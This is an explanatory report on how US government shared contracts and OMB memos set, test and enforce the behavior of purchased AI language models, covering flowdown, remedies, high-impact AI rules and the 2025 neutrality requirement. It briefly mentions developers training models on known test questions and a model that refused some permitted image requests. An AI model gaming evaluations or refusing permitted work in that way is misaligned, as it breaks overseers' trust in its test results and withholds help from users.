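# How shared government contracts set and check the behavior of AI models

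## How governments buy AI through shared contracts

A shared contract is an agreement that one public body negotiates with a seller and that many other public bodies can then buy from. Governments have long bought furniture, medical equipment and software this way, and they now also buy artificial intelligence, including chatbots and writing tools built on large language models (LLMs), which produce text in reply to a typed request. Besides price and delivery, some of these contracts cover how a model should answer, what the seller must test and disclose, and how soon it must report a change. Because many agencies buy on the same terms, a few sentences in one contract can apply to AI use across much of a government. Whether those sentences have any effect depends on contracting procedures that officials designed for other goods.

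The General Services Administration (GSA) is the US federal government's central buyer, and its main purchasing tool is the Multiple Award Schedule. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the Schedules as catalogs of products and services from preapproved vendors at established prices. US states have an equivalent, the master contract, which other public bodies join by signing an addendum.

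### One purchase, from catalog to server

Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot that summarizes claim files. The example is invented, but the steps are ordinary ones.

GSA first invites offers, negotiates prices and terms, and signs contracts with many vendors, perhaps years before the agency considers buying a chatbot. These contracts leave open how much anyone will buy and when. The company that signs is the prime contractor. For AI, it is often a reseller, which sells other companies' software and handles the paperwork of government sales. The reseller did not build the model and cannot retrain it.

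GSA or the agency may then add a blanket purchase agreement, which sets terms and prices in advance for things the government expects to buy repeatedly. GAO calls these "agreements (not contracts)". The government commits to buy when it places an order. The agency's contracting officer, the official with authority to commit public money, uses the order to specify the product, quantity, period and any further requirements the parent contract allows.

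When the claims staff log in, their requests go to servers that the developer owns or a cloud company runs. The agency receives no physical product, and it now depends every day on a company that may have signed no agreement with the government.

Buying through a shared contract is attractive because it is fast. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award. But an agency that uses a shared contract inherits terms somebody else wrote. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help draft plans for reducing disaster risk in local communities, and it used an existing contract because a new one would have missed its deadlines. That contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, so FEMA could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA has since retired the project. A shared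 contract with good AI terms would have let FEMA meet its deadlines and still require testing. Officials at all the agencies GAO selected said that vetted, reusable terms would help.

### Reaching the developer through flowdown

The government's contract is with the reseller, and its legal claims are ordinarily against the reseller too. Contracts reach the companies behind the reseller through flowdown, which requires the prime contractor to put a given clause into its own subcontracts. Flowdown is an old practice and mostly covers routine matters. For instance, GSA's rule on identity cards requires a contractor to pass the rule on to any subcontractor whose staff need access to a GSA building or computer system.

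Flowdown, which passes contract terms on to subcontractors, matters more with AI because only the firm at the bottom of the contracting chain can change the model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that GSA's June 2026 draft of an AI clause would have applied to developers, operators, integrators and service providers who might not be party to the prime contract. Under the final clause, in force since October 2026, flowdown depends on whether a subcontractor handles government data.

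Flowdown turns a developer's promise to the government into a promise to a reseller. If the developer breaks it, the reseller has to press the claim against a supplier whose product it needs to stay in business. Contract drafting can't fully remove this weakness.

### Which terms prevail

Commercial software comes with terms of service, which a user typically accepts by clicking a box. GSA's standard clause for commercial purchases overrides some of these terms. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memo by GSA's senior procurement executive with the regulation's text attached, gives the July 2026 wording. Under the clause, a term that would commit an agency to pay unfunded future fees or cover the vendor's losses is unenforceable, even if an employee accepted it, unless a statute expressly allows the payment. The clause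 also deletes terms that would subject the government to the law of a US state or a foreign country, except where federal law provides for it.

The contract's order of precedence is a ranked list that settles which document takes priority when two conflict. The schedule of supplies and services, which lists what the government is buying, ranks first. A group of government paragraphs on matters such as disputes and payment ranks second. The vendor's own agreement, minus the struck terms, ranks third. The specification, which describes what the product must do, ranks eighth and last. If only the specification required a model to flag doubtful answers, a contrary sentence in the vendor's terms of service could therefore override that requirement. GSA's AI clause avoids this problem because it overrides conflicting terms of service, click-through agreements and company policies, according to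 the law firm Wiley's October 2026 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Two other rules in the standard clause affect AI. A supplier may not revoke or suspend the government's rights on its own, except as the contract allows. If it thinks the agency has broken the agreement, it must bring a claim and keep performing in the meantime. A supplier also may not make material changes to its terms after the award without the government's signature. Koses counts as material any new term that alters the government's rights or obligations, raises prices, lowers the level of service or limits another right in the contract. This second rule applies to the wording of the agreement, however, and a supplier that replaces its model with a newer version may change the answers an agency gets without changing that wording.

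### Changing the standard terms by class deviation

Federal contract clauses appear in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers most agencies, and in supplements such as GSA's own. Amending these regulations normally requires a published proposal and a period for public comment. A class deviation is a faster way to change contract text. It is an approved departure from the regulation that applies to many contracts at once. Under the Koses memo, GSA's contracting officers may use new text as soon as GSA approves it and must use it from a listed date. Formal rulemaking comes later, and the text stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation.

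GSA issued its AI clause through a deviation rather than a formal rule, and the clause becomes mandatory on October 19, 2026 (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The agency had already taken two rounds of comments on drafts. For contracts already signed, the contracting officer decides whether to add the new text, and GSA's regulation calls for "appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor gets something of value in return. New terms therefore reach new contracts quickly but are added to existing ones unevenly. GSA can also withdraw the terms quickly, since it can rescind a deviation without first undoing a formal rule.

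### Why a model's behavior is awkward to buy

Older inspection rules depend on the items in a production lot resembling one another and staying the same after testing. Under GSA's inspection clause for manufactured goods, for example, the manufacturer runs an inspection system, and a government inspector may pull samples from a lot and test them. If goods turn out defective within a set period, normally twelve months, the manufacturer must replace or repair them at its own cost.

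Neither condition holds for a language model. It can answer the same question differently each time, and a small change in phrasing can also change the answer, so a single reply, good or bad, may be a fluke. Judging a model fairly takes many questions and an agreed rule for scoring the answers. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist.

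The product also changes during the contract because developers update their models continually. GAO warns of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time. Most of the contracts GAO examined in depth were for AI as a service, where the vendor supplies outputs on an ongoing basis and the buyer has no copy of the model to keep unchanged. Test results may therefore be out of date within a few months.

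Parties other than the developer can also affect what users see. Most chatbots work under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each user's messages. Other settings control which documents the model can search and which filters screen its answers. The developer, the reseller, a firm that built the chatbot on top of the model, or the agency itself may have written these instructions and settings. When an answer is slanted or wrong, each of them can plausibly blame another. GSA's clause addresses part of this problem by requiring the contractor to supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to configure and deploy the model properly where compliance depends on it.

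Agencies sometimes get AI without setting out to buy it. GSA once acquired software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot. GSA officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra the agency had not required. A buyer in that position can enforce AI terms only if the parent contract already included them.

### What an agency would have to prove

The AI terms in these contracts set requirements for the model's behavior, the vendor's effort and disclosure. GSA's clause includes all three kinds of requirement, and an agency could show a breach of some much more easily than of others.

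A behavioral term concerns what the model says, refuses or does. In the wording that Will quotes, the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The term names the contractor, but only the model writes answers, so it is most naturally read as a duty about the model's outputs. Any user can save a transcript of an overconfident answer as evidence. The two sides must then agree that the reliable information was incomplete, and decide how many such answers amount to a breach. The term sets no error rate, so the vendor can call every example an exception unless the contract also includes a fixed set of questions and a pass mark, which would make a breach fairly easy to prove.

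An effort duty concerns the vendor's conduct. The same sentence of the clause requires "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it gives priority to accuracy and objectivity. A vendor can meet this duty and still supply a model that makes mistakes, so even many bad answers do not prove a breach. The useful evidence is in training records and internal decisions that the agency does not ordinarily see. If the prime contractor is a reseller, it did not design or train the model at all. A breach of this duty is the hardest of the three to prove, which also makes the duty the easiest for a vendor to accept.

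A disclosure term requires the vendor to hand over a document, a test result or a notice. GSA's clause gives the contractor seven calendar days to report a "material change that materially increases" bias in the model's outputs, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance. An agency can check whether a notice was on time by comparing dates. But the vendor makes the initial judgment about whether a change is material, and an agency that has received no notice may never learn that there was anything to report. An agency that runs the same tests on a model every month has a chance of catching the omission.

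Loose drafting weakens any of these duties. Officials on Maven, a military program that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery, told GAO that the program began without well-defined requirements because speed was the priority. They then could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now writing metrics and model performance requirements into the follow-on contracts before awarding them.

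### Remedies, from correction to termination

The mildest remedy is corrective action. For manufactured goods, GSA can issue a Quality Deficiency Notice. The manufacturer must then start fixing the fault at once, report its plan or action within five working days, and stop further shipments until it has finished. For a model, corrective action would presumably mean a new system prompt, a stricter filter or a return to an earlier version.

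The AI clause lets the government stop using a model "at any time". This is broader than the June draft, which allowed suspension only until the vendor satisfactorily addressed the performance problem, and it means the agency doesn't have to argue over whether a breach occurred. The vendor is not similarly free to stop serving the agency. But suspension leaves the agency without the tool, and an office that has reorganized its work around a chatbot may hesitate to switch it off.

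Termination for cause ends the order or the contract because the vendor failed to do what it promised. Proof matters most at this stage, because the vendor can contest the decision and the government has to defend it. The law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the June draft of the AI clause required written notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The final version caps the vendor's liability for decommissioning the system at 25% of the affected order, so on a small order the vendor owes little even if the agency spends a lot on moving its work elsewhere. Failures that persist, or that recur across several contracts, can also lead GSA to consider debarment, which shuts a company out of new federal contracts. An agency that merely wants to leave can more easily let the order lapse or terminate for the government's convenience,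 which requires no fault on the vendor's side.

### The 2025 shift toward GSA and commercial products

Shared contracts matter more than they used to because the White House pushed federal buying toward them. Executive Order 14240, *Eliminating Waste and Saving Taxpayer Dollars by Consolidating Procurement* (2025), which President Trump signed in March 2025, put federal spending on common goods and services at about $490 billion a year. It directed agency heads to send GSA proposals for consolidating their purchases. ExecutiveGov (2025), a trade publication, reported that the order also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, 30 days to put GSA in charge of all government-wide contracts for information technology. In July 2025 OMB told agencies to consolidate buying through GSA. GSA, which runs the Schedule catalog,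 now also writes the rules for ordering from it. Those rules moved from the FAR into GSA's own regulation, a change that the contractors' association CGP welcomed in *Friday Flash 04/10/2026* (2026).

A second order, in April 2025, directed agencies to prefer commercial products and services over custom ones, as a 1994 statute already required. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it also required contracting officers to review all pending contracts for non-commercial products within 60 days. Revised FAR text now generally requires agencies to buy commercial products where possible, and in certain circumstances to use the Schedules and other government-wide contracts.

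For language models, these two policies are in tension. Consolidation gives GSA one place to write terms on how a model behaves. The preference for commercial products means that vendors offer the government the same model they sell to everyone else, and the more a vendor has to change that model for the government alone, the less it resembles what the second order told agencies to buy.

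## OMB's AI purchasing memos of 2024 and 2025

Before GSA had an AI clause, federal agencies took their instructions on AI contracts from OMB, which sends numbered memos to agency heads. A memo can order an agency to test a model or to put a certain term in its contracts, but it cannot bind a vendor. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), noted that *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* "governs only agencies' own use of AI" and creates no obligations for the public. A vendor takes on a duty only when a contracting officer writes it into a contract that the vendor signs. If that vendor is a reseller, the model's developer takes on the duty only if flowdown extends the term to it. An agency that leaves out a term OMB required has disobeyed OMB, but the vendor is not in breach of its contract.

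The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to advise agencies on using AI, and the later Advancing American AI Act required it to find a way to make AI contracts match that advice. The memos therefore come in pairs, one on use and one on purchasing. Because Congress had required the guidance, a new administration that disliked its predecessor's memos had reason to replace them rather than just cancel them.

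### The 2024 pair

Vought's predecessor, Shalanda Young (2024), set the Biden administration's rules on agencies' use of AI in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. This memo, M-24-10 of March 28, 2024, defined two kinds of AI that needed extra care. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organization that had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, their opportunities in areas such as housing and work, or their access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human safety, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Both definitions depend on how an agency uses a model. A chatbot that summarizes benefit claims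 would meet neither definition if it only saved staff some reading, but it would become rights-impacting once staff approved or refused claims mainly on the basis of its summaries.

By December 1, 2024, agencies had to apply a set of minimum practices to AI in either category or stop using it. They had to assess its likely effects, test it in conditions close to those of real use, and have someone outside the project review the results. Once the AI was running, they had to monitor it and repeat the human review and testing at least once a year and after any significant modification. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to look for unequal performance across demographic groups, tell people when its use led to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them choose a human instead. Before October 15, 2024, an agency could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. M-24-10 offered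 only recommendations on purchasing.

OMB turned many of those recommendations into requirements in M-24-18, which Young signed on September 24, 2024. OMB released the memo on October 3 with a fact sheet, the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, includes the memo's text under the title *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government*. Agencies had until November 1 to identify all their contracts for rights- or safety-impacting AI, and until December 1 to make those contracts comply, including ones they had already signed. They therefore had about two months from publication to renegotiate contracts that vendors had no obvious reason to reopen.

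For these contracts, an agency had to secure the right to monitor and evaluate the system regularly, such as every quarter or twice a year. The vendor had to allow access and time for tests in real conditions, or supply its own results in enough detail for someone to reproduce them where practicable. The agency had to choose the data for its independent tests and, as far as practicable, keep that data from the vendor, because a developer that has seen the test questions can train the model to pass them.

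The most specific time limit in M-24-18 was for disclosing incidents. "To the greatest extent practicable", agencies had to include a contract term requiring vendors to have a process for disclosing serious AI incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours, or in a timely manner based on severity. This period began when the vendor reasonably believed that an incident had occurred. Each agency decided what counted as serious, though OMB hoped that agencies would coordinate. A vendor on a shared contract with fifty ordering agencies could therefore have faced fifty definitions.

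M-24-18 also set terms for how general-purpose generative AI behaves, and it expressly covered purchases through the Multiple Award Schedules. Agencies had to make vendors use best practices to keep models from producing toxic, false, illegal or violent content. This was a duty of effort, so a breach would be harder to prove than if vendors had to guarantee the result. Agencies also had to make vendors mark realistic synthetic images, audio and video as AI-generated and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

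Most of these chatbot terms took effect only eleven days before OMB rescinded the memo. Outside the rights- and safety-impacting categories, M-24-18 applied to contracts from solicitations (formal requests for offers) that agencies issued on or after March 23, 2025, 180 days after the memo's date, and to renewals and extensions after that point.

### Rescission, and a gap before the new rules

President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind the 2024 memos at the start of his second term. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explained that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, and that the memos stayed in place. A new executive order of January 23, 2025, started a review of the inherited policies. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and M-24-18 with M-25-22, rescinding both 2024 memos. In the White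 House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

The old duties ended that day, but many of the new ones began later. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the new purchasing memo, set a start date 180 days away. The memo, M-25-22, applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts only if agencies exercise an option to renew or extend them after that date. For the six months in between, agencies issuing new solicitations had no binding OMB memo on AI purchasing. M-25-21, the memo on AI use, gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices, sixteen months after the deadline in M-24-10.

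### High-impact AI and its minimum practices

M-25-21 merged the two 2024 categories into one, called high-impact AI. A use is high-impact when the model's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, or people's access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and government services. A footnote in M-25-22 gives the phrase as "the primary basis". The slip could matter because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so an official who reads only M-25-22 might leave out uses that M-25-21 covers.

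OMB presumes that fifteen kinds of AI use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, deciding requests for federal benefits and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption. In 2024 only its chief AI officer could do so, based on a documented risk assessment, and the officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can do it by sending the chief AI officer written documentation, which OMB can see on request. The agency must still publish a summary of each such decision.

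An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment. If the agency has no access to the model's code or data, as is usual with commercial language models, it must query the service and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get back the results. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor for harm and for changes to the system, train the people who operate it, and maintain human oversight suited to the use. People affected by a decision must be able to get a human review and to appeal when appropriate, and users and the public must have a way to comment.

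Clara Langevin (2026) compared the two memos on AI use in *Who Governs Government AI?*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Langevin found that much of the 2024 list survived, but that OMB dropped the option to choose a human instead of AI and the duty to look actively for discrimination. OMB also dropped the yearly minimum for human review, and in M-25-21 it asks for "periodic" review "where feasible". It no longer requires agencies to tell people when AI led to a decision against them. This weakens the right of appeal, since people who don't know AI was involved may see no reason to ask for a human review.

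Agencies can still waive a practice. The test for a waiver is the same in the 2024 and 2025 texts, although Langevin described the 2025 standard as broader. The chief AI officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB did loosen other rules in 2025, making it easier to take a use off the presumed list and exempting pilots from the minimum practices. To be exempt, a pilot must be limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer. People must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot.

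### Contract terms before, at and after award

Under M-25-22, an agency planning a purchase must bring together officials from different fields to list the risks. It must also judge, as far as practicable, whether the system is likely to be put to high-impact uses, and tell bidders its conclusion when practicable. OMB recommends demonstrations in realistic conditions and strongly encourages contracts that define the results a system must achieve. When agencies compare offers, they must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable".

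These steps fit a shared contract poorly, because GSA settles the main terms before any ordering agency has specified what it will use the AI for. M-25-22 addresses agencies in general and does not divide the steps between GSA and the ordering agency.

The contract must, "where applicable", settle ownership, protect privacy and guard against dependence on one vendor. It must permanently bar the use of non-public agency data and outputs to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. For high-impact uses, it must ensure compliance with the minimum practices. It must also let the agency regularly evaluate the system with data the vendor cannot see, and must describe the vendor's testing procedures. OMB tightened the rules by extending the term on regular evaluation to AI contracts generally, since M-24-18 had required it only for rights- and safety-impacting AI.

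Under M-24-18, a contract could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested a system and what it found. M-25-22 narrowed this protection to disclosing the vendor's testing methods and test results "internally", so a vendor can apparently ask an agency to keep bad results from the public. It is also unclear whether "internally" includes other agencies that order the same model.

OMB encourages but does not require the terms that would deal most directly with a changing model. These would require the vendor to monitor performance, correct behavior that the contract defines as unacceptable, and meet a set standard before deploying a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short. M-24-18 had also only asked agencies to consider such terms. Agencies "should consider, where relevant", requiring advance notice of new AI features. All of this appears in a list of terms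 that agencies "must include", so a hurried reader could mistake it for requirements.

After awarding the contract, the agency must give the system an authorization to operate, the security approval that federal information systems need before deployment. It must then watch for new risks to privacy and civil rights. OMB recommends that agencies periodically review whether the system is worth its cost and, where feasible, set criteria for retiring it.

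The table compares the 2024 and 2025 pairs on four matters.

| | 2024: M-24-10 and M-24-18 | 2025: M-25-21 and M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | **Mandatory** for rights- and safety-impacting AI: the agency tests before use; the vendor gives access and time for tests, or supplies results | **Mandatory**: the agency tests high-impact AI before deployment; AI contracts generally, where applicable, provide access and time for independent evaluation, or the agency closely monitors the vendor's tests |
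| Monitoring | **Mandatory** for rights- and safety-impacting AI: ongoing, with human review at least yearly; the contract allows regular evaluation | **Mandatory**: ongoing for high-impact AI, with periodic human review where feasible; AI contracts generally, where applicable, allow regular evaluation |
| Incident notice | **Mandatory** to the greatest extent practicable for rights- and safety-impacting AI: within 72 hours, or in a timely manner based on severity | **No term**, mandatory or advisory |
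| Notice of new AI features | **Advisory**: agencies should require it before the vendor adds the feature | **Advisory**: agencies should consider requiring it, where relevant |

The removal of the incident term is the largest change. A vendor might find in March that an update has made its model misread dates in claim files, when the agency's next evaluation is due in June. With a contract term based on the 2024 memo, the agency could expect to hear within days if the fault counted as serious. An agency that follows M-25-22 and adds no terms of its own may keep using the faulty model for three months. The separate rules on security breaches and leaks of personal data don't cover wrong answers.

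M-25-22 also contains nothing like M-24-18's chatbot terms. OMB did not address the output of language models again until M-26-04, a later 2025 memo that requires them to be truthful and neutral. To help agencies draft terms, M-25-22 directed GSA to build an online library where agencies can share standard clauses and negotiated prices. Only executive branch agencies can use the library, so vendors and outside researchers cannot check it to see which terms have become common.

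### How far agencies had complied by late 2026

M-25-21 required agencies to publish compliance plans within 180 days, and Langevin reported that most appeared in September and October 2025. FedScoop, a trade publication on federal technology, found that most agencies adopted OMB's definition of high-impact AI, but some applied it more elaborately than others. At GSA, waiver requests go to the chief AI officer and a board of senior officials, and an AI safety team reviews potential high-impact uses. The National Archives will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The Department of Labor expected to grant none, as did the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small justice agency that was still writing its waiver policy.

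Langevin attributed much of this unevenness to staffing and money, and worried that the agencies with the fewest specialists would build the weakest safeguards. The problem predates the 2025 memos. Langevin cited a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by key federal AI policies.

When the April 3, 2026, deadline for the minimum practices passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs had met the requirements, as had NASA, GSA and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others still had steps to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

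Some agencies reduced the work by relabeling their AI uses. The Department of Energy reclassified the two deployed uses it had listed as high-impact, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact, FedScoop reported. This freed them from the minimum practices. The change may have been right, since an assistant that drafts emails is hardly a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But staff can use the same assistant to compare job candidates, and the label covers only the use that the agency declares. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses.

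The classification of federal hiring tools depends heavily on the words "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening. A footnote in M-25-21 supports OPM's position by allowing that AI can be part of a process in a listed area without being a principal basis for the decision. But M-25-21 also says that a use can be high-impact even with human oversight. If a model ranks 2,000 applicants and a manager reads only the top 50 files, the other 1,950 have in practice been rejected by the model's ranking, even though a person makes every job offer.

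Agencies' annual public inventories of their AI uses give a rough overall picture. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which AI Analytics compiled from them, counts 3,611 uses at 41 agencies. Agencies designated 445 of these, about one in eight, as high-impact. On each of the main safeguards, roughly seven in ten agencies reported nothing. The entries are self-reported, and an agency that left one blank may still have applied the safeguard. The figures also do not show whether agencies' contracts contain the terms that M-25-22 requires. Finding out means reading the contracts, as GAO did for a selection of them in its 2026 audit.

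## OMB's 2025 requirement that language models be truthful and neutral

On July 23, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which directs agency heads to buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". OMB's April 2025 purchasing memo, M-25-22, had set no standard for what a language model tells its users. The order gave OMB 120 days to issue instructions. OMB issued them three weeks late, on December 11, in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

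Trump justified the order with three examples. One major AI model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order attributes these failures to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it defines to include distorting facts about race or sex, but also using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

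### The two principles

Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

Under the principle of ideological neutrality, a model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order's only example of a dogma is DEI. OMB's memo restates the principle without that example, so it reads as an even-handed standard, but the order remains in effect.

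The duty on developers covers only intentional acts. If a model leans left because the text it learned from leans left, its developer has not broken that rule, although an official could still say that the model is not a neutral tool. The duty also has an exception for visible judgments, so a developer that deliberately gives its model a point of view can arguably comply by publishing the instruction that does so. Trump's order points vendors toward this route. It told OMB to let them meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, so OMB's memo is mostly about documents.

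### What vendors must hand over

Agencies must request four things in every solicitation for a language model:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer separates proper from improper uses;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training process, the known risks and the model's scores on standard tests;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
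- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

A vendor can supply all four without showing that its model is neutral. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) pointed out that many developers already published at least some of this information. OMB set no minimum level of detail for the cards. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) found that the card for xAI's Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

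An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and OMB suggests that public chatbots may need this. The enhanced request can cover the system prompt, particularly any instructions for handling incomplete or ambiguous information. It can also cover the kinds of output that filters block, the vendor's red-teaming, and how the vendor tested for bias and what it found. A vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose any prompts, filters or training it added. Agencies can also ask about training done outside the United States and about changes made to comply with the rules of any other government, a phrase broad enough to include a US state.

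OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it answers questions. This does little to hinder checks for political bias, since agencies can detect a slant more directly by asking the model questions than by inspecting billions of weights.

Compliance is harder to check when an agency buys a model through a reseller. The agency must obtain "sufficient information" to determine whether the model complies, but OMB concedes that what a reseller can supply depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. OMB asks agencies to "consider these nuances" and does not say whether they should abandon the purchase if the developer refuses.

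### Dates and exemptions

The terms became mandatory immediately for new solicitations and new orders, so even an agency that buys a language model through an older Schedule contract must put the terms into its own order. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they exercise an option to extend.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and to give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years, on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The executive order has no expiry date, so if the memo expired, agency heads would still have to buy compliant models, but they would no longer have OMB's list of documents to request.

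OMB exempts national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military operations, but encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses for its own administration and models under free, open-source licenses, though agencies should still do their own checks on those models.

The Pentagon buys plenty of software that the exemption doesn't cover. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on October 20, 2026, seven months after the March deadline, the Pentagon's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent acquisition leaders a memo calling compliance mandatory. Tenaglia attached a form for choosing which documents to require and template text for solicitations and contracts that each military branch can adapt. The Pentagon had earlier planned to measure bias itself. Its January 2026 AI strategy,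 quoted by Lee (2026) in *Flag On The Field*, ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, to be used as a primary criterion for purchases.

### The Energy Department's version

OMB left the wording to agencies, so each can write a different clause for the same model. The Department of Energy's acquisition letter of May 8, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), takes its title from OMB's memo. The letter includes the full text of a clause that contracting officers must insert.

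The letter applies only when AI is "a predominant function" of what the department is buying. OMB's memo has no such threshold and also covers language models inside other software. For now, the department has also excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of its national laboratories, because, according to the letter, the policy is difficult to apply to research. The clause therefore doesn't cover much of the department's most advanced computing work.

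For a covered purchase, the office that wants the AI first assesses its likely effects and what bias testing it needs. The solicitation should then set minimum accuracy levels and require bidders to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. If the department expects the AI to have a high impact, its chief AI officer must agree in writing before the award, and lawyers and cybersecurity staff must approve.

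The clause itself rewrites both principles. On truth, the contractor promises a system "oriented toward" accurate outputs and warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote them, which requires effort rather than guaranteed accuracy. On neutrality, the department asks for more than the order does. In its default behavior, the system must not systematically favor or disfavor any party, ideology or "viewpoint". This sentence does not mention intent, so an unplanned slant could breach it. A model that correctly tells a user that vaccines do not cause autism also disfavors a viewpoint, so on a literal reading it would satisfy the truth principle and break the neutrality principle. An official would presumably read the clause more sensibly, but the text contains no rule for choosing between the principles.

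The clause turns most of OMB's optional requests into standing duties. On request, the contractor must describe its system prompts, red-teaming and monitoring for bias. It must test for bias periodically, check compliance at least once a year unless the government specifies otherwise, and give advance written notice of material changes that are reasonably likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. The clause is unclear about who writes the bias tests, which it describes as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". The contractor runs the tests and gives the department summary results on request.

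If the contractor materially fails to comply, the department can demand a plan to correct the problem at the contractor's expense. If that fails, it can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history, or terminate the contract. The executive order also directed agencies to charge vendors for decommissioning a system after such a termination, but the department's clause does not mention that cost.

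The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, so in principle it covers a developer whose model is sold through a reseller. The reseller must still sign a promise to "design, configure, operate, and maintain" the model neutrally.

### Measuring political bias

Enforcing a duty not to favor any party depends on having a good test for it. Two developers published such tests in the months between the order and OMB's memo. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear during that period how companies could comply.

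OpenAI described its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Its researchers chose 100 topics, mainly from US party platforms and cultural disputes, and wrote five questions on each, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On border policy, for example, the neutral question was about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative question began with the claim that the country was being invaded. A second AI model graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

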